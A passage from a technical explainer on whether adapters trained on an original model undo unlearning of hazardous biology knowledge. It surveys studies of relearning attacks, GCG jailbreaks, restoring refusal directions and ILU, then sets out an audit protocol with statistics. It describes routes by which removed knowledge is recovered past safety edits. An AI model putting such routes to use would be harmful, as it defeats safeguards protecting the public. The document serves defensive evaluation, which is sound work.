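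They first tested the idea on a toy generator of handwritten digits that takes a list of eight numbers as its prompt. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0 and by subtracting a task vector. Then they searched grids of possible prompts. On a grid with five values for each number (390,625 prompts), some prompts still made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with high probability. The task-vector model was much less likely to draw one at every grid size they tried.

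At some edit strengths, Stable Diffusion stopped producing the concept when prompted with its name, but specially optimised inputs still recovered it. A stronger edit (larger k) prevented this recovery but also worsened pictures of unrelated things. Leaving some layers unedited reduced that damage.

The edit strength k also affects how much of the erasure remains after someone adds an old adapter. By the task-vector arithmetic used for the virology adapter, an old Van Gogh adapter whose change is close to T cancels nearly all of the erasure at k = 1. At k = 2, an erasing change of about T remains, as much as the k = 1 edit had without an adapter. Stacking two such adapters would cancel the k = 2 edit as well. A stronger edit could therefore give some protection against old adapters, but it would do more damage to the rest of the model. This is arithmetic on the weights, and Pham and colleagues'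 main experiments don't test it, because they vary the prompts without changing the edited model further.

An erasure that works only near the concept's name could fail if an old adapter changes how the model processes that name, much as text prefixes got past RMU.

### A theorem about downstream tasks

Sample images can't settle whether a model has forgotten something, so a mathematical guarantee would help. Wei, Malladi and colleagues prove one for topic models, which they regard as about the simplest language models, in *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (2024). A topic model ignores word order and treats each document as a mixture of r topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Training on m documents with a vocabulary of n words produces a table A with n rows and r columns that records how likely each word is under each topic.

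A user fits a head w, a list of r numbers, to use A for a task such as separating sports news from politics. The classifier computes xᵀAw for a document with word counts x. The head plays the role of the adapter, since the user trains it on a frozen A.

Wei and colleagues use a strict definition, which combines approximate unlearning with the condition that the model loses very little performance. They add calibrated random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. How many documents a developer can unlearn under these conditions depends on what the developer releases:

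| What the public receives | Documents that can be unlearned, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| A and w separately | m / (r²√(nr)) |
| Only the product Aw | qm / (r√(nr)) |

q lies between 1/r and 1 and is larger for simpler tasks. Dividing the second expression by the first gives qr, so hiding A allows up to r times as many deletions. The developer can also leave A unchanged, because nobody outside can see it.

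When A is public, the developer has to unlearn from A first, and the old head then no longer matches. In an invented example with a single topic, suppose A is one number, a = 2, and the correct output is 6. The user fits w = 3, because 2 × 3 = 6. If unlearning changes a to 1.5, the old head gives 4.5, and refitting it would change w to 4. Anyone who knows that the correct output was 6 can also divide it by the old w to recover the old a, whereas a head fitted on the unlearned model would reveal only the new a. To meet the strict definition, the developer therefore has to refit the head or account for the information the old one reveals.

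The same reasoning applies to the contract adapter, because its training depended on the original weights. Under the strict definition, an unlearned model with an old adapter isn't equivalent to a retrained model with a retrained adapter, even if it answers no biology questions. This distinction matters most when the aim is to erase a person's records. For hazardous knowledge, developers mainly care whether anyone can get the answers.

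Open-weight language models and their adapters are normally released separately, since users download the model from its developer and adapters from one another. Wei and colleagues, however, call it unrealistic to release A and w separately, because they see no obvious case in which someone would want one without the other.

The theorem can't predict what an old adapter would do to a language model. It assumes that every topic has an "anchor word" that appears under no other topic, and that the loss used to fit the head has a single minimum. A head only weighs the finished features, so it can't change how the model computes them. LoRA changes matrices throughout the network, where each layer's output feeds the next, and an adapter could disturb a block there.

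### Safety updates for language models

Most language-model experiments of this kind deal with refusal. Fine-tuning a model that refuses harmful requests often makes it refuse less, even when the training data are harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to restore refusal by adding one fixed weight change to many fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

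They fine-tuned the model on instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, on code, and on maths, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. To compute the safety change, they trained the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracted the resulting weights from the chat model's. They then added half of this difference to each fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over the training topics. CATQA is their own set of 550 harmful questions.

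| Fine-tuning | Test | Before the safety change | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Three existing benchmarks | 18.6 | 5.1 |
| LoRA | CATQA | 33.6 | 12.2 |
| Full | Three existing benchmarks | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Full | CATQA | 22.2 | 4.3 |

The existing benchmarks are a fairer test than CATQA, which supplied the 100 questions used to build the safety change. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried setting a random 30% of the fine-tuning's weight changes to zero and scaling up the rest, which often helped with LoRA. A user loading an old adapter wouldn't do this, so plain addition may work slightly less well than the best results.

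Because weight changes can be added in any order, each repaired LoRA model has the same weights as a more strongly safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with an old adapter loaded onto it. This makes the experiment the closest language-model equivalent of loading the contract adapter onto the autumn release. Most of the added suppression remained with the old adapters loaded.

This test was harder in one respect than a test on the contract adapter would be, because Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused harmful requests while the adapters were being trained. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning therefore pushed the weights partly against the safety direction, and they write D as the ideal task change minus λ times the safety change. Adding γ times the safety change reduces that opposing part to (λ − γ) times the safety change. There is no reason to expect such an opposing part in the contract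 adapter.

*LSSF* (2026) follows a similar recipe but keeps only the low-rank part of the safety change before adding it to the fine-tuned model.

### How far a refusal direction carries over

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, transfer a single direction instead of a whole weight change. They subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts, and search for the layer and position where the resulting direction r, scaled to length 1, best controls refusal. They then write it into the fine-tuned model:

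W' = W + α r rᵀW

This strengthens whatever part of the layer's output already points along r. One comparison used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical text. The table shows how often GCG, an automated search for prompts that get past a refusal, succeeded against that model.

| Direction written into the weights | Layer changed | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 |
| From the original model | Where refusal appears in the fine-tuned model | 4 |
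| From the original model | Where refusal appears in the original model | 20 |
| From the fine-tuned model | Where refusal appears in the fine-tuned model | 25 |
| From the fine-tuned model | Where refusal appears in the original model | 27 |

The original model's direction worked better in the fine-tuned model than the fine-tuned model's own direction. It was less effective against other attacks. When the attacker changed the sampling settings and left out the usual chat formatting, the attack's success rate fell only from 18.4% to 10.8%. With the formatting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

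The choice of layer matters for unlearning because a developer who edits three layers of the original model, as RMU does, can't adjust the edit for each adapter that users load later. If fine-tuning changes which layers handle a behaviour, the edit could partly miss that behaviour. A small contract adapter probably causes less of this change than a medical fine-tune does.

Chhabra and colleagues' update multiplies the fine-tuned model's own weights, so it isn't strictly a fixed U. If W = W₀ + D, the update is α r rᵀW₀ + α r rᵀD. The second term is usually small because D is small next to W₀, so for a given r, α and layer the update is close to a fixed change computed on the original model.

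In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on refusals and added them to Qwen2.5-7B over three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. The success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. This is some evidence that successive low-rank changes with the same aim can build on each other. But the later adapters were apparently trained with the earlier ones in place, unlike old adapters that other people trained separately.

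### Why refusal is a poor guide to knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain that information. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the safety change only had to make the model decline harmful requests again. The tests counted how often it complied and didn't check whether it still contained the information.

Refusal is also easier to transfer between models because many kinds of harmful requests can trigger it through the same direction, as the medical Llama results suggest. Biology knowledge consists of many separate facts, so an unlearning method that truly removed it would have to change whatever stores each one. A change that did this in the original model might miss facts that a fine-tuned model had relearned or stored elsewhere.

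The refusal results are most relevant to unlearning methods that work by suppression. Like refusal, RMU seems to detect hazardous text and then add a fixed direction to the activations. If so, RMU's suppression might survive most old adapters about as well as the added refusals did. Partial failure matters more for unlearning, though. A model that gives a harmful answer to 5% of harmful questions is much safer than one that does so for 19%, but a user who wants one particular biology fact can keep asking in different ways.

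### What nobody has tested

A search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that loads adapters trained on the original language model onto its unlearned version and tests the result on the forget set. One of the closest results was an image-model study by Polowczyk and colleagues, who trained their adapters after the erasure. The search didn't cover experiments that add an unlearning change, from a method such as NPO or RMU, to language models that users have already fine-tuned. Such an experiment would answer the same question, and one may exist.

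Several more specific measurements also appear to be missing. The experiments above don't compare adapters trained on the same data before and after unlearning, which would show how much protection comes from the old adapter having been trained without the block. They also don't test whether several old adapters that don't restore the knowledge individually do so when combined. For image generators, the community-model tests show pictures but report no scores, and they use either an eraser that adjusts to the prompt or a replacement text encoder. A scored test of a fixed erasing change would be the closest image-model substitute for the missing language-model experiment.

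## How to test whether existing adapters bring the knowledge back

An auditor can test this directly by loading adapters trained on the original model onto an unlearned model and evaluating it on the forget set. The experiment takes little compute, but mistakes at several points would produce a believable wrong answer.

### Build the test on invented facts

Invented facts, like those about the made-up authors in TOFU, make the best starting point because the auditor can build a model that never saw them. The auditor trains one copy of an open model on all the invented authors to make the original model, then applies unlearning to get the unlearned model. A second copy, trained on all the authors except the forget set, is the reference.

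Much of this material already exists. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) released more than 450 models, including some that were trained on the TOFU forget set, some that were not, and some unlearned with one of eight methods. An auditor who uses them only has to train the adapters. The paper's experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, so a result on these models may not hold for much larger ones.

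The auditor must also choose an unlearned model worth testing. The table shows scores from Dorna and colleagues on a scale of 0 to 1. A higher forgetting score means less of the knowledge is detectable, and utility combines general ability with fluency on the forget set. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and IdkNLL trains the model to answer that it doesn't know.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility |
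|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 |

IdkNLL left most of the facts available, so an adapter would have little to bring back. GradDiff went far past the reference, leaving its model less likely to give the true answers than one that never saw them. An adapter that only moved this model back towards ordinary guessing would seem to restore knowledge. SimNPO comes closest to the reference and is the cleanest model to start with. RMU belongs in the test too, because further training easily undid it on Zephyr-7B. Its low utility may partly reflect garbled answers on the forget set. For their stress tests, Dorna and colleagues dropped any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, and an auditor could look for a milder RMU setting that stays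 within that limit.

But TOFU may overstate how well unlearning holds up for facts learned in main training. When Deeb and Roger ran their further-training test on invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, models unlearned with GradDiff, or by training on wrong answers, reached less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. With RMU, the birthdays largely came back. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but a TOFU test that finds no recovery is still weak evidence that unlearned biology knowledge would stay removed.

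The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the actual release with WMDP questions. This test has no reference, so the auditor cannot measure how much of a rise comes from facts the adapter itself supplies. Instead, the auditor has to search the adapter's training data for overlap with the forget set.

### Choose the adapters

Six adapters would cover the main possibilities. Four should be trained on tasks unrelated to the forget set, such as contract summaries, school maths, programming and translation. The fifth should cover a neighbouring subject. For TOFU, this could be questions and answers about real writers. The sixth should be a general chat adapter trained on varied instructions.

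For the TOFU test, the auditor has to train all six adapters on the original model, because no public adapters exist for a model trained on the invented authors. When auditing a real release, the auditor should download the adapters people use with the earlier version of the model.

The layers an adapter covers also matter. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, for common models the PEFT library adapts a preset list of matrices, such as the query and value matrices in the attention layers. An adapter with these defaults shares no matrices with a typical RMU edit. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation describes a setting that adapts all the linear layers instead. Training one or two of the six adapters with each setting would show whether sharing matrices with U makes a difference.

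Each adapter needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, since one run might disturb the suppression by chance where another doesn't.

Six adapters give 15 pairs and 57 possible stacks of two or more. Testing each adapter alone, every pair and all six together takes 22 runs per model, and the overlap between U and D can help the auditor choose any larger stacks to add. The auditor should stack the adapters at full strength. Merging two adapters with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, as the *LoRA* documentation shows, shrinks both changes and could keep the pair below a threshold that it would otherwise cross.

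It is also worth running each single adapter at two or three times its normal strength, because a user may increase the strength of an adapter that seems weak.

### Check that each adapter has loaded

An adapter usually comes as two files, one with the matrices and one with the configuration. *Tutorial 502* from Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service, shows an example configuration for Qwen3.5-4B. It lists the base model's name, a rank of 16, an α of 32 and 13 kinds of layer to adapt. The auditor should review these entries before running anything.

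The **base model** entry in the adapter's configuration can cause the most serious error. If the auditor gives the adapter's name to the standard loading command in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the software loads the base model named in that configuration. For an old adapter this is the original model, so the auditor would be testing the original with its own adapter and would see the knowledge come back in full. To avoid this, the auditor should load the unlearned model first and then attach the adapter to it. As a check, the auditor can then turn the adapter off, which should return the forget-set score to that of the unlearned model.

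Hugging Face warns that a common error is to call the function that creates a new adapter instead of loading a trained one. A new adapter changes nothing, so the forget-set score would stay the same, and the auditor could mistake this for robust unlearning.

The parameter names in the adapter file must match those in the model. If they don't, PEFT may only print a warning about missing keys and load a model that behaves as if it had no adapter. The auditor should check for these warnings and confirm that the number of adapted layers matches the configuration.

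An adapter can also include full copies of certain layers, such as the output layer, that were trained without the low-rank restriction. Loading the adapter replaces those layers of the unlearned model with copies that descend from the original model. This removes any unlearning change in those layers, so W₀ + U + D no longer describes the result. The configuration lists these layers under `modules_to_save`, and an auditor who finds any should test the adapter with and without them.

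The auditor should check which scaling rule the adapter uses, because the Thinking Machines example would have a scaling factor of 2 under the usual rule and 8 under the square-root variant. Some configurations also set a different rank or α for individual layers, and software that ignores these entries will apply a change of the wrong size.

Two LoRA variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, modify the base weights before training starts. The adapter is then trained on the modified weights, so A and B may not hold the whole difference from the original model. The auditor should leave such adapters out of the first round, or recompute D as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights.

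The auditor also has to keep the settings the same in every run. A chat model takes its input in a template, a fixed arrangement of markers around each message, which may change in a new release. The auditor should use the template from the adapter's training for all the models, and the same numerical precision, because rounding alone can bring back removed knowledge. Hugging Face advises switching the model to evaluation mode, which turns off the random dropout that some models use in training, and fixing the random seed if the model samples its answers.

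An auditor who stacks adapters has to confirm which ones are active. In Transformers, selecting one adapter by name disables the others but leaves them in memory, so a test meant to combine two adapters may use only one. A different command activates all the attached adapters, and another lists the active ones.

The last check is whether the adapter still does its own task. The contract adapter should summarise contracts about as well on the unlearned model as on the original. If the unlearned model summarises no better with the adapter than without it, the auditor should compare its next-word probabilities with and without the adapter on a few prompts. If the probabilities are identical, the adapter never loaded. If they differ, the adapter loaded but lost its skill, and the forget-set result is still valid for that adapter.

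### The comparison and its controls

In the core test, the auditor asks four models the same questions: the original model, the original with the adapter, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model with the adapter. Comparing the first two shows how the adapter affects the knowledge before unlearning, and comparing the last two shows whether the adapter brings any of it back.

Three controls help explain a rise. The first is a random adapter with the same rank, size and layers as the trained one. PEFT can start an adapter with non-zero random values, an option the *LoRA* documentation recommends only for debugging and testing. The random adapter's size will be arbitrary, so the auditor has to rescale its B matrix in each layer to match the trained adapter. If the trained adapter's change in a layer has a size of 0.6 and the random one's has a size of 2.4, multiplying the random B by 0.25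 makes them equal. Several random adapters are better than one.

The second control is a new adapter, trained on the unlearned model with the same data and settings as the old one. Comparing the two shows how much protection comes from the order of adapter training and unlearning.

The third comparison is the reference model with and without the old adapter. The reference model never learned the forgotten facts, so any rise in its score on them comes from something the adapter adds, such as facts stored in its own matrices or a general improvement in answering questions.

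| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Old and random adapters both raise the unlearned model's score | The suppression breaks under almost any change of that size |
| The old adapter raises it and random ones don't | Something the adapter learned weakens or bypasses the suppression |
| Only the new adapter raises it | Recovery depends on training with the suppression active |
| The old adapter raises the reference by as much as the unlearned model | The adapter supplies the gain itself |

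If no adapter raises the score, the auditor still needs to know whether the test could have detected recovery. Deeb and Roger built a model that could be used to check this. They froze the second half of Llama's layers and taught it invented birth dates until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and used GradDiff on the second half to unlearn some of the dates. Accuracy fell to 35% on those dates and was 82% on the others. The unlearned dates must still have been in the first half, which unlearning did not change, and further training quickly raised accuracy on them to 83%.

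An auditor could make the same kind of model, one that merely hides knowledge, with TOFU authors and run the old adapters on it. If the adapters recovered the facts from that model but not from the ordinary unlearned model, this would suggest that ordinary unlearning had removed the facts or blocked them more firmly. If they recovered nothing from the model that hides the facts, they would probably pose little risk to other models of that kind.

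### What to measure

The auditor should use at least two measures on the forget set, because each misses some things. Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to interpret. TOFU includes five wrong answers for each question, which GPT-4 wrote to resemble the right one, so the auditor can make four-choice questions by shuffling the right answer with three of the wrong ones.

Accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so it can miss a partial return of knowledge that a second adapter might complete. The truth ratio from Maini and colleagues is more sensitive. It is the average probability the model gives to the wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. A model that knows the fact should have a ratio well below 1.

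Dorna and colleagues tested how well such measures separate 30 models that had seen the TOFU forget set from 30 that hadn't. For a random pair with one model from each group, the truth ratio ranks the two correctly about 95% of the time, and extraction strength does so 92% of the time. Extraction strength was more robust when they trained the models further, and they rate it the most reliable measure overall. But it requires the exact wording, so in this test a chat adapter that changes the model's style could lower the score without affecting what the model knows.

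ROUGE, a common score for free-text answers, separated the two groups only 79% of the time. TOFU's version measures the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. For example, one true answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, even though the fact is wrong. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU answers before it learned anything about the authors and 0.98 afterwards.

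A second language model can judge the written answers better. *MAAT* (2026), a method for unlearning from adapters, uses a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether each answer contains the true fact, and also reports ROUGE. The auditor should also have a person read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, because multiple-choice scores can overstate how much usable knowledge has returned.

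The retain set shows whether the adapter affects the model in general. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the sizes of the TOFU sets for this purpose, in order of increasing distance from the forget set: 400 questions about invented authors that the model should remember, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. When Maini and colleagues unlearned ten authors with GradDiff, scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. The 117 world-fact questions can only reveal large changes, because the standard error at 80% accuracy is almost 4 points. A broad test such as MMLU would add precision.

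### Recovered share, with a worked example

The recovered share expresses the result as one number:

recovered share = (unlearned with adapter − unlearned) / (original with adapter − unlearned)

The recovery ratio is 0 if the adapter brings nothing back and 1 if the unlearned model does as well as the original with the same adapter. The denominator uses the original with the adapter because an adapter can lower the forget-set score even without unlearning, and the unlearned model can't fairly be expected to beat that lower score.

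The following scores are invented. They are percentages on 1,000 four-choice questions about forgotten authors.

| Model | Without adapter | With old adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 68 |
| Unlearned | 30 | 42 |
| Reference | 30 | 31 |

The adapter raised the unlearned model's score by 12 points out of a possible 38 (68 − 30), so the recovered share is 12/38, or about 32%. If the denominator used the original model's score without the adapter, the share would be 12/40, or 30%.

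The adapter also raised the reference model's score by one point. Because the reference was never trained on the facts, the auditor can attribute that point to the adapter itself and subtract it, which leaves 11/38, or about 29%.

The reference scores 30% instead of the 25% expected from guessing, because even an untaught model can sometimes rule out an option. In a similar control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, trained it on some of them, and measured at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest.

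A plain ratio of accuracies, like the one they use, would be 42/68 here, or 62%, about twice the recovered share. The unlearned model would score 30/68, or 44%, on this ratio even without an adapter.

The recovered share is unstable when its denominator is small. If an adapter lowered the original model's score to 35% and raised the unlearned model's score from 30% to 32%, the share would be 2/5, or 40%, even though the 2-point rise could easily be chance. Auditors should always publish the scores as well as the share.

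### How certain the result is

A score from 1,000 questions is an estimate. For two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is at most about

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

if the two models' answers are unrelated. For 30% and 42% on 1,000 questions, this gives √(0.00021 + 0.00024), which is 0.021, or about 2 points. The 12-point rise is almost six times its standard error, so chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. The same reasoning gives the recovered share a standard error of about 5 points, and a 95% range of roughly 22% to 41%.

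Because both models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the adapter turned 150 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones, for the same net gain of 120. The standard error would be √(180 − 120²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that controlled comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller.

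Correlation between questions about the same author can increase the standard error. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 1,000 questions would cover only 50 authors, and an adapter that brings back one fact about an author may bring back others. If the changes on two questions about the same author have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19ρ). The standard error of 2.1 points becomes 3.6 at ρ = 0.1 and 6.9 at ρ = 0.5, where the 12-point rise is no longer clearly distinct from chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, cites a similar case in which repeated answers to the same question made the true standard error more than three times the usual estimate.

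A simple remedy is to resample whole authors. The auditor draws 50 authors at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, recalculates the recovered share, and does this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the recovered share, including that from its denominator.

TOFU's forget sets have 40, 200 or 400 questions, which limits the changes an auditor can detect. When both scores are near 30%, the standard error of their difference is about 10 points on the smallest set and 3 on the largest, without accounting for questions that share an author. An auditor using the 40-question set could miss a 12-point rise.

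A rise too small to notice isn't enough to show that an adapter does *not* bring knowledge back. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, uses equivalence tests and a null test. In an equivalence test, the auditor decides beforehand how small a rise counts as none, say 5 points, and concludes that the adapter is harmless only if the whole range of plausible values stays below that limit. If there is no measured rise, the 95% range is about 4 points either way on 1,000 independent questions, which is just narrow enough, but about 6 points on 400 questions, which is too wide. In a null test, the auditor compares the unlearned model with itself, for example with the adapter's strength set to zero, and checks that the difference is no larger than the expected noise.

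Testing many stacks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the 22 runs had a real effect and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 68%, assuming the runs were independent. The auditor should confirm any promising stack on questions held back from the first round.

### How the test can mislead

**A loading fault can look like robustness.** If the adapter fails to load, the unlearned model scores the same with and without it, for example 30% both times. The auditor can detect this by testing the adapter's own task, where the score also stays the same. A partial fault is harder to spot because an adapter that loaded in only half its layers may still improve its own task somewhat. The auditor should therefore compare that score with the original model's and check the number of adapted layers.

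Unlearning sometimes damages a model broadly, and an adapter can repair some of the damage, as the school maths training did for one GradDiff model. This general improvement can look like recovery of forgotten facts. Comparing with the reference won't reveal the problem, because the reference was never damaged, but checking the retain set will. If the adapter raises scores on remembered authors, real authors and world facts by about as much as on the forget set, the auditor can't attribute the rise to forgotten facts.

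To keep the answer format from affecting the score, the auditor can compare the probabilities the model gives to the four options instead of reading its written answer.

**Guessing on multiple choice.** Some unlearning methods push a model away from the right answers so strongly that it scores below chance. If such a model scores 15% and an adapter disturbs it enough that it answers at random, its score rises to 25% without any knowledge returning. A score that rises towards the reference's but not above it is a sign of this. When the unlearned model starts below the reference, the auditor should replace the unlearned model's score with the reference's in both parts of the recovered-share formula, so that only a rise above the reference counts.

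A damaged model may also choose the same letter every time, which gives about 25% accuracy on shuffled questions. Counting how often the model picks each letter reveals this. Written answers are an independent check, because a model that is guessing will rarely produce a fictional author's birthplace without seeing the options.

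## What to do with the result before releasing or relying on the model

The test gives the developer of the autumn release forget-set scores for the unlearned model with each old adapter and with several random ones. The next step depends on which adapters raised the score. The table assumes every adapter loaded correctly and the test can detect hidden knowledge.

| Adapters that restore knowledge | Likely cause | Response |
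|---|---|---|
| None | Unlearning removed the knowledge, or blocked it in a way these adapters don't disturb | Release the model, list the adapters tested, and test new adapters separately |
| Only those on the forgotten subject | The adapter supplies the facts itself, or its change opposes U | Warn users about these adapters, and correct those that oppose U |
| Unrelated ones too, but not random ones | Ordinary training changes something the suppression depends on | Repeat the unlearning with a method designed to survive fine-tuning, then retest |
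| Random ones too | Almost any change of that size breaks the suppression | Don't describe the knowledge as removed; distil the model or retrain it |

Fixing the autumn release protects only the people who use it. While the spring release is still available, someone who wants the biology knowledge can download that instead. The fixes matter most for organisations that chose the autumn release because of the unlearning and could bring the knowledge back by accident.

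### Clues from the unlearning run

The developer can often learn more about the cause without any adapters. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. Each run continued past the point where damage to general performance reached 0.1%, and the attack never raised WMDP accuracy above its level at that point. To illustrate with invented figures, if accuracy had fallen from 65% to 45% by that point and to 28% by the end, the attack could bring it back to 45% at most. A developer who finds recovery could therefore return to a checkpoint from before the damage began and accept weaker but more durable forgetting. The attack was new training, so the same limit may not apply to adapters trained on the original model.

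*Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses activations at intermediate layers to compare the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. A model without the fact should give the right answer the higher probability about half the time. After unlearning with a gradient-based method, the share was about 20%, particularly in layers 18 to 27. To rank the right answer lower that consistently, the model must still distinguish it from the wrong one. The paper's own method brought the share to about 50%. A developer could run this check on a release that passed the adapter test, because a score far below chance suggests hidden knowledge that an untested adapter might restore.

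### Making the unlearning stable under fine-tuning

If unrelated adapters restore the knowledge, the developer can repeat the unlearning with a loss that anticipates later training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, proposed ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), which adds one term to an existing method such as NPO or RMU:

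total loss = unlearning loss + λ (dL/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

L is the ordinary training loss on an unrelated task, such as school maths, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output, so w = 1 leaves the output unchanged. The added term is large if slightly scaling the output up or down would lower L, and zero if it wouldn't. λ controls how much the term counts.

If w multiplies the scores the model gives to possible next words, dL/dw is the average score under the model's own probabilities minus the score of the correct word, averaged over the text. Suppose two possible words have scores of 2 and 0, and therefore probabilities of 88% and 12%. The average score is then 1.76. If the first word is correct 88% of the time, the correct word's score also averages 1.76, and the term is zero. So the term is zero when the model's confidence on the maths data matches how often it is right.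 This is a weak condition, because changing individual weights in training could still lower the loss. The formula alone doesn't explain why this should keep biology forgotten, so the case for ILU rests on its results.

Wang and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using school maths (GSM8K) for the added term. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on six tasks: school maths, sorting news, judging film reviews, and three tests of language understanding. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The second column of figures is the average across the six tasks and three points during each training run.

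| Model | Biology before fine-tuning (%) | Biology during fine-tuning (%) | MMLU before fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 | 58.2 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 57.5 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 56.7 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 55.5 |

ILU cut the recovered share for RMU from about 84% to about 10%. The models also learned the six tasks about as well, with an average accuracy of 82.3% for RMU with ILU and 82.4% for RMU alone. Five of the six tasks were new to the ILU model. Using three tasks in the added term instead of one gave no further benefit. The NPO result is less useful, because a stable 44% means the model kept about half of its margin over guessing.

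A model that can't reproduce a text word for word may still be able to answer questions about it. On the MUSE news articles, fine-tuning on one of the language tasks raised the NPO model's score for reproducing passages from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the 58.4 it had before unlearning. With ILU, that score stayed at zero, but after the same fine-tuning the model still scored 48.7 on questions about the articles, compared with 65.0 for NPO alone.

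ILU gave less protection when the new training used the forget set itself. After one pass over 60 forget-set samples, biology accuracy rose from 32% to 64% for RMU and from 32% to 46% for RMU with ILU. With another method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), it rose only from 34% to 40%. SAM looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, so it is the natural method to try if random adapters break the suppression. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM's benefits varied between settings and were sometimes slight. Adding the paper's own method, MCU, to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning on all three test sets.

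ILU also did worse in the informal independent replication. Wang and colleagues reported that NPO with ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 27% to an average of 30% during training on school maths, while the replication found a rise of 17 points on the same base model. Averaging over training may explain part of the difference, since the average includes early points where less has come back.

All of these experiments fine-tuned the unlearned model. None of them loaded an old adapter, so ILU's benefit against old adapters is unknown.

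One of Wang and colleagues' measurements does bear on old adapters, though. They fine-tuned the original model and compared the resulting weight change with U. Like D, this change was trained on the original model, but not necessarily with LoRA. Its cosine with U was −0.92 for NPO and −0.64 for NPO with ILU. If D had the same cosines and were the same size as U, it would cancel 92% of U along U's direction in the first case and 64% in the second. For unrelated tasks, old adapters would then be far more dangerous than we would expect from the order of training.

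There is reason to doubt that the result holds for unrelated tasks. The paper doesn't name the fine-tuning data when it discusses the cosines, and elsewhere it describes the weight changes for school maths and for WMDP as nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject would explain a strongly negative cosine much better. A developer can check particular adapters by computing the cosine between U and each adapter's D, and should do so before trusting a test on only a few of them.

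### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

A more thorough response is to transfer the model's behaviour to different weights through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes unlearning a model first and then using it as the teacher for a student that starts from random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs, but has no access to knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights and doesn't appear in those outputs.

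A developer can't infer from a model's outputs alone that knowledge has gone, however closely they match those of a reference model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two nearly agreed. When they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

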